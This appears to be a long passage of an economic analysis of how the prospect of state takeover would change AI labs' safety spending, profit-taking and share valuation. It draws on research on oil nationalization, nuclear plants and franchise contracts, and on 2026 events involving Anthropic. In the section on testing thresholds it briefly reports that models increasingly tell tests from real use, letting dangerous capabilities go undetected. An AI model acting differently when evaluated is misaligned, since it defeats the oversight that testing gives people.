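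A dollar spent on improving a model already on sale also returns $1.20, but $1.00 of that comes before the threshold. At the same 30% risk, the owners expect $1.14 and go ahead. They would drop the safety project at any risk above 25%, while the product project would still break even if the takeover were certain.

The same thing happens to whole budgets. Suppose a firm spends 100 on safety and 100 on products, with the same diminishing returns as in the earlier numerical example and the timing just described. A 30% risk of takeover cuts product spending to about 90 and safety spending to 64. Safety's share of the budget falls from 50% to about 41%.

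Safety work such as fixing a fault that customers complain about pays back quickly, while research on how to control systems that do not exist yet pays back slowly, if at all. The threat of a takeover would therefore also shift safety work away from such research and toward work that pays back sooner, much as the Chinese farmers cut back on organic fertilizer and kept buying the kind that lasted one season.

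Compensation could solve the problem if it covered safety work. In the example, the owners would go ahead with the work if the state paid them one-sixth of what it would have earned after the threshold. But a valuer looks at sales, contracts and equipment. Two labs with the same revenue may look alike in the accounts even if one has spent years learning to control its next system. A valuer who used share prices, as the 1949 steel law did, would count that work only if investors had noticed it. The recovery rate could therefore be 60% for the firm as a whole but close to zero for its safety research.

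How much society loses depends on what the state does with the research. If a state-run lab would use all of it, 100% of its value survives, and owners who cancel the project because it returns $0.96 to them cancel work worth at least $1.20 to society. The work is probably worth much more than that, because an accident would also hurt people who own no shares.

### How effort follows rewards

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a similar problem inside companies. They model a worker who has several tasks, some easier to measure than others, and who earns a fixed wage plus a bonus for each measured result. Because the worker's attention is limited, a larger bonus for one task draws effort away from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would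 neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer can measure part of the work well.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to equipment. A worker who earns a bonus for output has reason to wear out the employer's machine, because nobody can easily measure how much value the machine has lost, so the employer does best to keep the bonus small. If the worker owns the machine, he bears the cost of the wear himself, and a large bonus does much less harm. They think this helps explain why people who own a franchised store face strong incentives while managers of identical company-owned stores often get no bonus.

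The owners of an AI lab normally have a reason to spend on safety, since they will suffer later if they neglect it now. The prospect of a takeover weakens that reason a little, much as a worker has less reason to maintain a machine that belongs to someone else. The owners still keep the revenue from this year's sales, but the state may be responsible for the condition of their systems in five years.

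One remedy in the model is to give easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A lab can set up a separate safety team whose pay does not depend on sales, so that no engineer has to choose between a bonus and a careful check. This does little against a takeover threat, because the owners set the team's budget and the threat makes them care less about the long run. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that restrictions can replace rewards when performance is hard to measure. A rule against releasing a model before certain checks are done would take the place of a reward for careful checking, whatever the owners expected.

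### Ownership and quality that no contract can specify

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) compares private and state ownership, using prisons as its main example. A prison's manager can look for ways to cut costs and ways to improve quality. No contract can list all of these in advance, so the manager's incentives depend on who has the right to approve a change. A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone. To earn anything from an improvement, he has to negotiate a higher price with the government, and the model assumes the two sides split the gain equally. A state employee needs approval for both kinds of change and gets a smaller share of the benefit, partly because the government can replace the employee and keep the idea.

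Suppose a prison could save $1 million by hiring cheaper guards, but this would do $600,000 of harm that the contract does not cover. A private owner would keep the whole saving and ignore the harm. He would also earn $500,000 from an improvement worth $1 million to the public. If half the value of a state employee's ideas would be lost when the employee left, the employee would get a quarter of the net gain from each idea, or $250,000 for the improvement and $100,000 for the cost cut. Private ownership therefore gives stronger incentives both to improve quality and to cut costs, so a private prison is generally cheaper than a state-run one, but its quality may be higher or lower.

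Hart and colleagues do not include a threat of takeover, but it is easy to add one. If there is a 30% chance that the state takes the prison before the improvement pays off, the improvement is worth only $350,000 to the owner, while a cut that saves $1 million today is still worth $1 million. The threat therefore weakens the owner's incentive to improve quality but not the incentive to save money by cutting it. An AI lab that expects a takeover would face much the same incentives for any safety work that its contracts and the law do not require.

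The model assumes that the savings from a cost cut always exceed the harm it does. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that this could be wrong, for example if a contractor failed to train its guards. It could easily be wrong for AI, where a lab might save a few million dollars by skipping work that would have prevented a far more expensive accident. Hart and colleagues also find that the case for state provision grows stronger as cost cutting does more damage to quality. Supporters of nationalizing AI could use this finding to argue for owning the labs, but it doesn't justify threatening for years to take them over.

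### When safety spending protects the owners

So far the takeover risk has not depended on how much the firm spends on safety. Suppose instead that the state will step in after a serious accident, and that $1 billion of safety spending lowers the probability of takeover by one percentage point. If the owners would lose $500 billion in a takeover, that spending is worth $5 billion to them, before counting any customers it wins. It would pay for itself if it lowered the probability by 0.2 percentage points.

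This can easily outweigh the effect of late returns. In the first example, $1 billion of safety work returned $0.96 billion at a 30% risk of takeover, leaving the owners $40 million short. With $500 billion at stake, the work would break even if it also lowered that risk by 0.008 percentage points.

In a takeover, the owners would lose the value of their company minus any compensation. If the company is worth $500 billion and they expect to recover 60% of that, they stand to lose $200 billion, so the one-point reduction in the risk of takeover is worth $2 billion to them. If they expect full payment, the reduction is worth nothing. Compensation therefore weakens the owners' reason to prevent an accident that would lead to a takeover, although it also encourages safety work whose benefits come late, provided the valuer counts that work.

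Labs may also free-ride on each other's safety spending. If an accident at any lab would lead the state to take over the whole industry, each lab pays for its own safety work but shares the benefit with its rivals. Suppose five labs each have $500 billion at stake, and $1 billion of safety spending by one lab lowers the risk of a takeover by 0.1 percentage points. The spending is worth $2.5 billion to the industry but only $0.5 billion to the lab that pays, so the lab won't do it alone.

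### What the firm expects to trigger a takeover

A firm's guess about what would trigger a takeover affects what it spends on safety.

| Expected trigger | Effect of safety work on the takeover risk | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| A serious accident | Lowers it | More safety spending |
| Public or official alarm | Lowers it if people notice the work | More spending on visible safety |
| A level of capability | Changes it little | Less long-term safety work |
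| The result of a safety test | Testing can raise it | Less testing |
| Refusing to remove safeguards | Raises it | Weaker safeguards |

Alarm and harm are different triggers for a takeover, because people can be alarmed by something harmless or fail to notice something dangerous. The export order of June 2026 came close to an alarm trigger, since officials were apparently worried about a jailbreak and lifted the order after Anthropic made promises about security. Other labs had good reason to spend more on preventing jailbreaks, but less reason to work on dangers that officials had not asked about. A firm that fears alarm also has a reason to keep quiet about its near misses, which makes it harder for other labs to learn from them.

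In the case of the Pentagon's ultimatum, by contrast, Anthropic's safeguards increased the risk of state intervention. If a safeguard raises the probability of takeover by one percentage point and the owners stand to lose $500 billion, it costs them $5 billion in expectation. A lab that watched both episodes could conclude that it should have strong defenses against jailbreaks and few restrictions on what the government does with its models.

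If crossing a capability threshold triggers a takeover, safety work does not prevent it, so the first example applies. A firm may also decide to stay below the threshold. Its dollar of safety work then returns only $0.40, because it never builds the systems that would have earned the later $0.80. The firm also needs less safety work without those systems, but its rivals may be building them without the benefit of its research.

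A rule that triggers a takeover based on a test result can discourage a firm from finding out what its models can do. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion to its owners believes there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. A thorough test would find the capability, and the state would then take the lab without compensation, so testing costs the owners $100 billion in expectation. If they do not test, a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing an accident that destroys the company, so they expect to lose $10 billion. Owners who care only about money would therefore choose not to test, even if an accident would harm the public far more than it harmed them.

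The problem comes from what follows a bad result. If the lab only had to delay the release and fix the model, at a cost of $5 billion, the test would cost an expected $1 billion and prevent the $10 billion loss. The incentive is also weaker if somebody else has to run the test. But the American process for giving the government early access to models is voluntary, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were voluntary too. It also found that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Good measurement therefore takes effort and money from the labs, and a takeover threshold based on the results would give them less reason to provide either.

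The Cairo Review's analysis suggests that a lab makes a takeover more likely by publicly admitting that a model is unsafe to release. If so, the most candid labs face the greatest risk of takeover.

### Nuclear plants after a change of owner

Nuclear power offers some evidence on how ownership affects safety. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at these reactors with changes at the ones the utilities kept, and found that safety improved after the sales, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would put profit before safety. The sold reactors had fewer fires and fewer of the unplanned power changes that point to a malfunction, and their workers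 received less radiation. They also produced more electricity.

Hausman's explanation is that a reactor costs a lot to build and little to run, so an owner who sells at market prices loses a large profit every day the plant is shut. Regulated utilities could recover their costs from customers, so they had less to lose from a shutdown. If this is right, owners take more care when they expect to keep the profits from a plant that runs well, and would take less if they expected a takeover.

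The improvement itself is in doubt. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrects what it describes as problems with the data and methods in this research, and finds much smaller effects. When 2008 and 2009 are excluded from the data, the sales have no statistically significant effect on unplanned events. These results still give no sign that profit-seeking owners made the plants less safe, but they are much weaker evidence that those owners made the plants safer.

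Hausman's cautions matter more for AI than the main result does. Nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, so the study uses smaller incidents that probably go along with it. The explanation also depends on a regulator with the power to shut an unsafe plant. The result might not hold for a plant about to close, because an owner with no future profits to protect might skip some repairs. The study did not test this last case, which is the closest to a lab that expects a takeover.

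### Maintenance near the end of a contract

Private companies often run water networks, railways and roads for a fixed number of years and then hand them back. Like a firm that expects a takeover, they may lose the asset before an investment has paid off. *Partenariats public-privé et investissements de fin de contrat* (Chong and Huet, 2009) examines French water contracts in 2001. A water pipe lasts about 50 years, and because it is underground, the town cannot easily check whether the company has replaced it or what it is worth.

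The researchers had no figures for investment, so they looked at the fixed charge on water bills, which is split between the company and the town. The town uses its share to pay for its own investments. That share was about 0.2 percentage points higher with each year closer to the end of the contract. For contracts more than eight years old, it was 0.65 points higher with each year, or about 6.5 points over ten years. This suggests towns took over investments that companies no longer wanted to make. Companies lost only about one contract in ten at renewal, so a fairly small risk of losing the network may have been enough to discourage them from investing.

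The evidence is indirect, though. Chong and Huet compared different contracts in a single year, and the older ones predated reforms in 1993 and 1995 that increased competition and shortened contracts. They also could not tell from their data whether any pipes went unreplaced. If the towns made up the whole difference, only the source of the money changed. A government could similarly fund safety research that AI labs dropped, but like the towns, it would know less than the operator about what work was needed.

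Most British train companies had franchises of about seven years, while a train lasts 30 years or more. Yet Affuso and Newbery (2000), in *Investment, Re-procurement and Franchise Contract Length in the British Railway Industry*, found that companies invested more in trains as the end of the franchise approached. They suggest that the companies wanted to impress the regulator and win the next franchise, and to make it more expensive for a rival to enter. The companies also took little risk, because they leased the trains from other firms.

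New trains are easier to see than water pipes, which might explain part of the difference. A firm that hopes to keep its business by behaving well has reason to spend on what officials will notice. If so, an AI lab under threat might publish more safety reports and hire well-known researchers while cutting back on work that outsiders could not judge. Two studies of such different industries cannot establish this, especially since the leasing companies carried most of the risk in rail.

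A state could instead require owners to hand over the asset in good condition. *Maintenance Incentives in Highway Concession Contracts* (Gonçalves and Gomes, 2007) models a company that receives a road in nearly new condition and must return it that way. In the main case, the company neglects the road early on and repairs it heavily later, so the road gets worse for the first half of the contract and better for the second. A longer contract leaves the road in worse condition throughout. The company waits partly because large repairs cost less per unit than small ones in the model.

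An inspection rule might work better for AI than for roads, because a lab that did not know the takeover date could not count on catching up on safety work just before it. But inspectors can check a road surface much more reliably than they can check whether a model is safe. A lab also cannot undo the damage from an accident that happened while it was neglecting safety.

### Models of AI firms' safety incentives

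Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models an AI company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the language model gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency bears the loss. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training, and they bargain over the fee for using the language model. Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because its safety work benefits all the agencies and its fees recover only part of that benefit.

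A takeover risk would further weaken the provider's incentive to spend on safety. If it receives half of the gain from its safety work and there is a 30% chance that the state takes it over first, it can expect only 35 cents for each dollar of benefit. In the model, a minimum safety standard raises safety spending, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, so it offers little evidence about the accidents most likely to cause a takeover.

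None of these studies measures how the prospect of a takeover affects safety spending at AI firms. Tsoy's work is theoretical, and the others concern different industries. To measure the effect, researchers would need consistently defined safety budgets from labs, before and after a change in the takeover risk. Even the June 2026 order would be an awkward test, because it both made state control look more likely and showed labs which safety failures officials cared about.

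## Taking profits early before a takeover

Owners who expect to lose a company can also engage in early value extraction, which means taking money or benefit out of the firm sooner than they would if they expected to keep it. Most of the theory comes from oil, because an owner who sells a barrel today cannot sell it next year.

### Why a threatened owner pumps faster

In 1975 the economist Ngo Van Long worked out that an oil company should pump faster if the state might nationalize its field at some unknown date, because it may lose any oil it leaves in the ground. The risk has the same effect on extraction as a higher interest rate.

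Suppose a barrel sells for $100 today and the owner can earn 10% a year in the bank. With no risk of takeover, waiting pays only if the barrel will sell for at least $110 next year. If there is a chance h that the state takes the field first and pays nothing, next year's price has to be at least $110/(1 − h). The last column of the table shows how an owner with 100 barrels would divide them between two years if each year's revenue follows the square-root formula used earlier, in which selling more in one year lowers that year's price.

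| Takeover risk in the year (h) | Price next year that makes waiting worthwhile | Barrels sold in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $110 | 55 |
| 5% | $116 | 57 |
| 10% | $122 | 60 |
| 30% | $157 | 71 |
| 50% | $220 | 83 |

Compensation gives the owner less reason to sell early. If the risk of takeover were 30% and the state paid 60% of what the remaining oil would have earned, the price that makes waiting worthwhile would fall from $157 to $125, and the owner would sell 61 barrels in the first year instead of 71.

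*Rapacious Oil Exploration in face of Regime Switches* (van der Ploeg, 2017) models an owner who faces the same risk every year that a new government will start taxing oil revenue heavily. If the tax would take all the revenue and the yearly risk is as high as the interest rate, the paper's formula implies that the owner sells twice the usual share of the remaining oil each year. If the tax takes only part of the revenue, sales fall back to the usual share once it arrives, because the owner then pays the same rate whenever the oil is sold. The waste therefore comes from the threat of the tax rather than the tax itself. The threat also leads the owner to explore less for new oil.

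Pumping faster helps only if the owner has a safer place to put the money. Van der Ploeg notes that Konrad, Olsen and Schöb showed in 1994 that if everything else the owner could buy is equally at risk, the owner pumps at the normal rate and spends more. Money seems to leave oil countries where property is insecure. According to the World Bank's *Oil, Politics and Offshore Accounts*, a 10% increase in petroleum wealth went with a 2.2% increase in offshore deposits, but only in countries with bad institutions. That finding is mostly about rulers and the people around them, so it is weak evidence of how companies behave.

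### What oil producers did

Long's argument and van der Ploeg's model leave out the cost of extracting oil. Suppose equipment that pumps 10 barrels a year for two years costs $1,800, and oil sells for $100 a barrel. Ignoring interest, the owner earns $1,000 in the first year and another $1,000 in the second if the state has not taken the field by then. The equipment pays for itself only if the risk of a takeover is below 20%. At a 30% risk, an owner who already has the equipment pumps faster, but one who would have to buy it leaves the oil in the ground.

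Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, tested which effect is larger. They estimated how investment across countries depended on political conditions, such as the type of government and the frequency of revolutions, controlling for income, schooling and trade. They used the political part of that estimate as an index of how secure ownership was in each country, then compared the index with the use of oil and forests.

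Where ownership was one standard deviation more secure, companies drilled about 46% more wells a year and pumped about 25% more of their known reserves. But people cleared forests faster in countries where ownership was less secure. A one-standard-deviation difference in security changed forest cover over five years by 2.3 percentage points, about half the average change. Cutting trees takes little equipment, so fear of losing the forest discourages little investment.

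The index hardly changes over time within a country, so these results come from comparing countries that also differ in other ways. When Bohn and Deacon compared each country only with itself over time, the effects on drilling and pumping were no longer statistically significant. When they estimated a separate effect on pumping for each political condition, democracies still pumped faster than monarchies, but countries with more guerrilla warfare and assassinations also pumped faster. They tentatively suggest that the type of government affects whether companies are willing to buy equipment, while violence leads companies to expect that they may soon lose the oil.

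A later study of political violence fits that explanation. Merrill and Orlando (2020), in *Oil at risk*, compared monthly output at nine state oil monopolies in the Middle East and North Africa with records of political attacks. Each additional attack in a month was associated with about 0.25% higher output six to fifteen months later. The increase was larger for attacks on institutions that protect ownership, at about 0.7% for an attack on the police and 1.9% for an attack on the government. But more than four-fifths of the attacks were in Iraq, where output was also recovering from the 2003 invasion. The results held when the researchers allowed for the Iraq war, though that may not fully rule out the recovery as an explanation.

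Foreign oil companies in Venezuela cut investment and raised output long before the state took them over in 1975. In 1958 the government raised its share of oil profits from 50% to 65% and announced that it would grant no more concessions. Çakır Melek (2014), in *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of “News”*, argues that the companies expected a takeover from then on. They cut capital spending by more than 70% between 1958 and 1961, while spending in the rest of the world was stable, and they drilled few wells until 1975. Yet output kept rising until 1970, and from the early 1960s the companies pumped more oil each year than they added to reserves. Higher taxes could explain the fall in drilling but not the rise in output, although some of that rise may have come from wells drilled in the boom before 1958.

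The best-designed study, *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2026), finds that oil companies slowed production when the risk of expropriation rose. Until the late 1960s, American, British and French companies could hope that their governments would send troops if a weak state seized their fields. Those governments then largely stopped doing so, and expropriations multiplied. The study measures how long each of 7,450 oil and gas fields took to produce two-thirds of its 35-year output. For fields run by companies from the three powers in countries with weak institutions, this time rose by two to four years relative to fields in countries with strong institutions. Companies from other rich countries showed no clear change, which makes it less likely that the 1973 oil shock was responsible.

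Paltseva and colleagues explain the delay with a version of Thomas and Worrall's model, in which a company starts small and pays the state more later. The state's share of the proceeds did rise by about 20 percentage points.

These findings may differ because the companies were at different stages. The fields in the last study were new, so the companies could still decide how much to build and when. In Venezuela the wells already existed, and the companies had no future deal to protect because the government had ruled out new concessions. Early extraction is therefore most likely when the owner has already paid for the asset and expects no further dealings with the state.

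### Selling a model does not use it up

A lab can sell access to an AI model without using it up, whereas an oil company depletes its field as it pumps. A lab that fears a takeover therefore has no stock to sell off early, and it already wants to sell as much access as it profitably can. The threat affects only choices in which the lab gives up something later to get money sooner, such as releasing a model before testing is finished.

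Competition already pushes labs to release models early. If a new model loses half its value in a year because rivals overtake it, testing it for three more months costs the lab about 16% of the model's value. A takeover risk of 5% a year, with no compensation, raises that cost to about 17%, and a risk of 30% raises it to about 23%. The threat of takeover therefore adds little to the pressure from rivals unless the lab thinks a takeover is both likely and close.

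The threat of takeover can also delay a release. If the lab expects the release to alarm officials and trigger a takeover, it may keep the model private and use it for its own research, which also lets it benefit from the model before any takeover.

Moving a lab's patents or a copy of its model to a foreign subsidiary does not protect them from a state that takes the parent company's shares, because the state gets the subsidiary too. To avoid the loss, owners have to move the value out of the company altogether, for example through a dividend, or sell their shares. A share sale takes nothing out of the company, but it passes the risk of takeover to the buyer, who presumably pays less because of it.

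All of these actions have ordinary explanations, so evidence of early extraction has to come from their timing or their cost.

| Action | Ordinary reason | What would point to fear of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with less testing | A rival is about to release one | Labs hurry before a vote or court ruling, whatever their rivals are doing |
| Selling existing shares | Staff and early investors want cash | Sales jump after news about a takeover |
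| Paying dividends | The company has more cash than good projects | Payouts rise while the company is borrowing to build |
| Licensing a model for an upfront fee | The buyer knows its own market better | The lab accepts much less money in total to get it sooner |
| Moving assets abroad | Cheaper electricity or lower taxes | The lab pays more to operate in a country that protects owners better |

### Anthropic's cash

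Anthropic had more reason than most labs to fear the state in 2026, and its filing to sell shares to the public shows how it was using its money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and he titles his section on dividends "There Will Be No Dividends".

Owners who expected the state to take the company within a year or two would be unlikely to leave $131 billion in it. They would also avoid long projects, but by Mowshowitz's count the company had committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power. A company trying to take profits early would also have sold its Mythos model to anyone, but this one kept it from general sale.

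This is good evidence that Anthropic's owners were not taking out money on a large scale, but weaker evidence that they did not fear a takeover. Fast-growing technology companies rarely pay dividends, and Anthropic needs the cash for its computing bills. It also had little profit to hand out, since its cash flow in the first half of the year was only $3.9 billion. The owners may see some risk of a takeover and still expect to gain more from growth than they would save by withdrawing money.

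Share sales are just as hard to interpret. Freedman notes in *Anthropic files for IPO* that a stock market listing raises money from more investors and could let employees sell shares they have earned. Raising money increases what the state could seize, so a company would not do it to take value out before a takeover. Employees may sell because they fear a takeover, but many would want to sell some of their shares anyway.

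### How looting differs

In *Looting*, Akerlof and Romer (1993) describe a more harmful way to take money out of a company. In the 1980s the US government insured the deposits of savings and loan associations, which lent mainly for housing, and had to pay when many of them failed. In *The Looting of America's Coffers*, Leonhardt (2009) summarizes the argument that investors borrowed huge amounts, made big profits in good times and left the government with predictable losses.

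Suppose the owners of a savings association could earn $10 million by running it honestly. They could instead pay themselves $15 million by making reckless loans that will leave $50 million of deposits unpaid. If the government covers the deposits, the owners gain $5 million by choosing the loans, and taxpayers lose $50 million.

Owners who fear a takeover usually take only what already belongs to them, and the damage comes from taking it too soon. This differs from looting, in which owners take more than the company is worth and rely on someone else to pay its debts. The two could overlap in AI if owners expected the state to honor a lab's contracts after a takeover, because they would then have less reason to care how much the lab promised to pay for computing power in later years. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are not evidence of this, because a growing lab has an obvious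 use for it.

Better compensation for a takeover makes owners less eager to withdraw money beforehand, but it does not stop looting by owners who can leave their debts to the state. Preventing looting requires honest accounts, supervision and penalties.

### Rules against stripping a company

A state that plans a takeover can try to stop the owners from taking money or assets out of the company first. Britain's 1977 law nationalizing aircraft makers and shipbuilders, for example, included safeguards against the "dissipation" of assets, meaning deals that left a company poorer before the state took it. Such rules can let the state reverse these deals, limit dividends or subtract the losses from the owners' compensation.

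Suppose owners see a 30% chance of a takeover and expect to recover 60% of the company's value if it happens. A dollar they leave in the company is worth 88 cents to them, so they would rather pay it out as a dividend. If the state will subtract every dollar of dividends from their compensation, a dollar paid out is worth only 70 cents to them on average, so they leave it in.

A simpler solution is for the state to compensate owners in full for the firm's cash. A valuer can easily count money in the bank, and owners who expect to get all of it back have no reason to withdraw it. The temptation would remain for things that are harder to value, such as research.

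Limits on payouts also discourage investment. Investors will put in less money if they may not be able to take it out, which matters most for labs that depend on selling new shares. A government can apply the limits from the day it announces a takeover bill, but if the trigger is a lab crossing a capability threshold, nobody knows the date in advance. The state would then have to keep the limits in force for years or accept that owners might take money out before they began.

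Keeping assets in place does not make owners invest in them. In 1971 Venezuela passed a law that would transfer the oil companies' plants and equipment to the state when their concessions ended, and that gave a ministry a share in managing the industry. Çakır Melek reports that the number of wells drilled in Venezuela fell by 53% over the next four years, while drilling in the United States increased.

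In her simulations, a sudden nationalization would have cost Venezuela more at first but less in the long run, because the companies would not have had years to deplete their reserves. That seems to favor surprise, but a state known to prefer surprise gives every company reason to fear a takeover at any time, including companies it never intends to take over.

Taking profits early can itself provoke a takeover. Çakır Melek suggests that Venezuela's government may have seen the fast pumping as looting and become keener to nationalize. An AI lab that paid large dividends while cutting back on safety testing could expect a similar reaction. Limits on dividends would not stop the lab from releasing models too early, so a government worried about that would also need to require certain tests before release.

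## How investors price the risk

The discount investors should demand on an AI firm's shares for takeover risk depends on how likely a takeover is each year, how much compensation shareholders would receive, and whether a takeover is more likely when the firm does well.

### The discount in a share price

Suppose a share will pay its owner D in cash next year, and the payment then grows at a rate g. Investors want a return of r, which they could earn elsewhere at similar risk. If the share's price is V, its owner receives D over the year and the share gains gV in value. There is also a chance h, the yearly takeover risk, that the state takes the share and pays only a fraction c of its value, the recovery rate. On average this costs the owner about h(1 − c)V a year. The price settles where the total equals the return investors want:

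D + gV − h(1 − c)V = rV

Solving for the price gives

V = D/(r − g + h(1 − c))

If D is $1, r is 10% and g is 6%, a share with no takeover risk is worth 1/0.04, or $25. A 2% yearly risk of a takeover in which shareholders recover half the value adds 0.01 to the denominator and lowers the price to $20.

An average loss of only 1% a year lowers the share price by 20% because the risk recurs every year. The reduction is larger when growth is fast, since more of the share's value then lies in the distant future.

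| Growth of payments (g) | Price with no takeover risk | Price with a 2% yearly risk, half recovered | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 | $9.10 | 9% |
| 6% | $25 | $20 | 20% |
| 8% | $50 | $33.30 | 33% |

AI labs are most like the last row. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* put Anthropic's expected price at about 31 times its annualized July revenue. That price makes sense only if most of the profit comes years from now.

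The discount is much smaller if investors think the risk is temporary. If the 2% risk lasted only four years, the length of one presidential term, the $25 share would lose less than $1.

A takeover threat might also raise r. Investors with shares in many industries can absorb the loss of one lab, but they would find it harder to avoid losses from a takeover of the whole AI industry. In *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, Axios expects most institutions to hold nearly the entire sector, and several of the largest technology companies own stakes in the labs.

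### When success triggers the takeover

The formula assumes that a takeover is equally likely whether the firm does well or badly. If a capability or revenue threshold triggers the takeover, only a successful firm is at risk, so the same probability of takeover can cost investors far more.

Suppose a firm has a 50% chance of ending up worthless, a 40% chance of being worth $1 trillion and a 10% chance of being worth $10 trillion. In half of the $10 trillion cases, the state takes over the firm and pays $2 trillion for it.

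| Outcome | Probability | Owners receive if takeovers never happen | Owners receive under the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Moderate success | 40% | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Great success, no takeover | 5% | $10 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Great success, then takeover | 5% | $10 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Average | | $1.4 trillion | $1.0 trillion |

A 5% chance of takeover lowers the firm's value by 29%, even though the state would pay the owners $2 trillion, which is more than the whole firm is worth today. If the same 5% risk applied equally to every outcome, and the owners again recovered 20% of the firm's value, the value would fall by only 4%.

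The history of oil supports the link between success and takeover. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, studied nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006. They found that governments were more likely to nationalize when political institutions were weak and when high oil prices made the fields more valuable. In their model, when the price is high, a government gains more by seizing the revenue now than by taxing the company for years.

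Oil is only a loose comparison for AI. A high oil price raises every producer's profits at once and does not depend on any one company's skill, while a lab's success depends on staff who might leave after a takeover. American institutions are also stronger than those of most countries that seized oil fields. If investors expected the state to take over only failing firms, such as British Steel in 2026, the discount would be close to zero.

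### Evidence from earlier share and bond prices

Investors can react to a change in takeover risk before the public knows about it. Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011), in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, studied multinational companies that had lost property to governments the United States secretly planned to overthrow. A successful coup might return that property. After officials authorized a coup in top-secret meetings, the shares of a fully nationalized company beat what the wider market would predict by an average of 9% over four days, and by more than 13% over sixteen days. More of the total gain came after the secret authorizations than after the coups themselves.

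This is good evidence that share prices respond to the chance of losing or regaining property, although it comes from a handful of operations. Apparently someone with access to the plans traded on them or passed them on. If officials began seriously planning to take over an AI lab, its shares might fall well before the announcement, and a researcher who measured only the price change on the day of the announcement would underestimate the effect.

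Bond prices can be used to track political risk over time. In *Political Risk Spreads*, Bekaert, Harvey and colleagues (2014) started with the extra interest that a country pays on its dollar bonds compared with US Treasury bonds. Some of that extra interest reflects the country's economy, world conditions or how hard the bonds are to sell, so they used political risk ratings to estimate the part due to politics. Where that part was one percentage point lower, net foreign direct investment was about 12% higher.

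The political part of the interest rate is similar to h(1 − c) in the formula, where a risk of one percentage point cut the share price from $25 to $20. But analysts may rate a country as safe because its economy is successful, a problem that also affects the cross-country studies. The method also cannot measure political risk in the United States, because it uses American bonds as the benchmark.

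British utilities are a closer comparison for an American lab, because their investors faced a specific plan in a rich democracy. Labour promised in 2017 to nationalize water companies, energy networks and Royal Mail. It later proposed to pay owners in government bonds, at a value set by Parliament, with possible deductions for pension deficits and past asset stripping. National Grid and SSE put some of their British businesses under foreign holding companies, which might have let them claim compensation under investment treaties.

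Labour lost heavily on December 12, 2019, and the next morning shares in several of the companies it had threatened to nationalize rose by roughly 5% to 10%. If a 7% rise came entirely from reduced fear of nationalization, investors must previously have expected an average loss of about 6.5%. For example, a one-in-six chance of a takeover at 60% of the companies' value would imply roughly that loss.

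However, shares in British banks and housebuilders also rose sharply that morning, and Labour had not proposed to nationalize them. The election result also made Brexit more certain and removed the prospect of higher taxes on business. The regulator was about to set new limits on water bills, so water share prices over the longer period reflect both the nationalization threat and ordinary regulation.

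### Reactions to the events of 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic led some observers to worry about the company's funding. According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), venture capitalists had traditionally avoided startups that dealt closely with government, except in biotechnology, because politics and procurement were too unpredictable. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, warned that a supply-chain designation would make investors doubt whether Anthropic's next round of growth was worth funding, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

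Investors kept funding Anthropic after the dispute began, and its valuation reached $965 billion. By June 9, Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analysis for the data firm PitchBook, was asking what the company would have to show to justify that figure. The designation therefore probably did not scare most investors away. They may still have priced in the risk, because the company was growing fast and might have been worth even more without the dispute. Some may also have valued the stance that caused the dispute. One early investor described to Fortune (2026) a belief that language models would never succeed unless people could trust them.

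After the June export controls, Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, asked whether Anthropic's valuation of near $1 trillion fully allowed for a government willing to switch off the company's flagship product overnight. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told her that anyone betting on AI companies should have expected government intervention. He predicted that the two sides would make up and then clash again within weeks. He also thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of a similar order.

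Anthropic had no listed shares at the time, so the closest thing to a daily price came from derivatives. One contract on Hyperliquid, an online derivatives exchange, appears to have tracked Anthropic's value. It fell about 3.7% that month on headlines about government intervention, according to the Miami Herald.

Even if takeover fears caused the entire fall, investors could have held very different beliefs about the risk. With r at 10% and g at 6%, a 3.7% fall matches a permanent yearly takeover risk of about 0.3% if investors would recover half the value. It also matches a 7% chance of a levy like the one in the Sanders bill, which would take half the company for nothing. If a takeover came only with great success, as in the $10 trillion example, a chance of less than 1% would be enough to explain the fall. The fall may also have had little to do with ownership, because an order that stops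 sales is bad for any company. Mowshowitz notes that prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about 4% in October after disappointing quarterly revenue.

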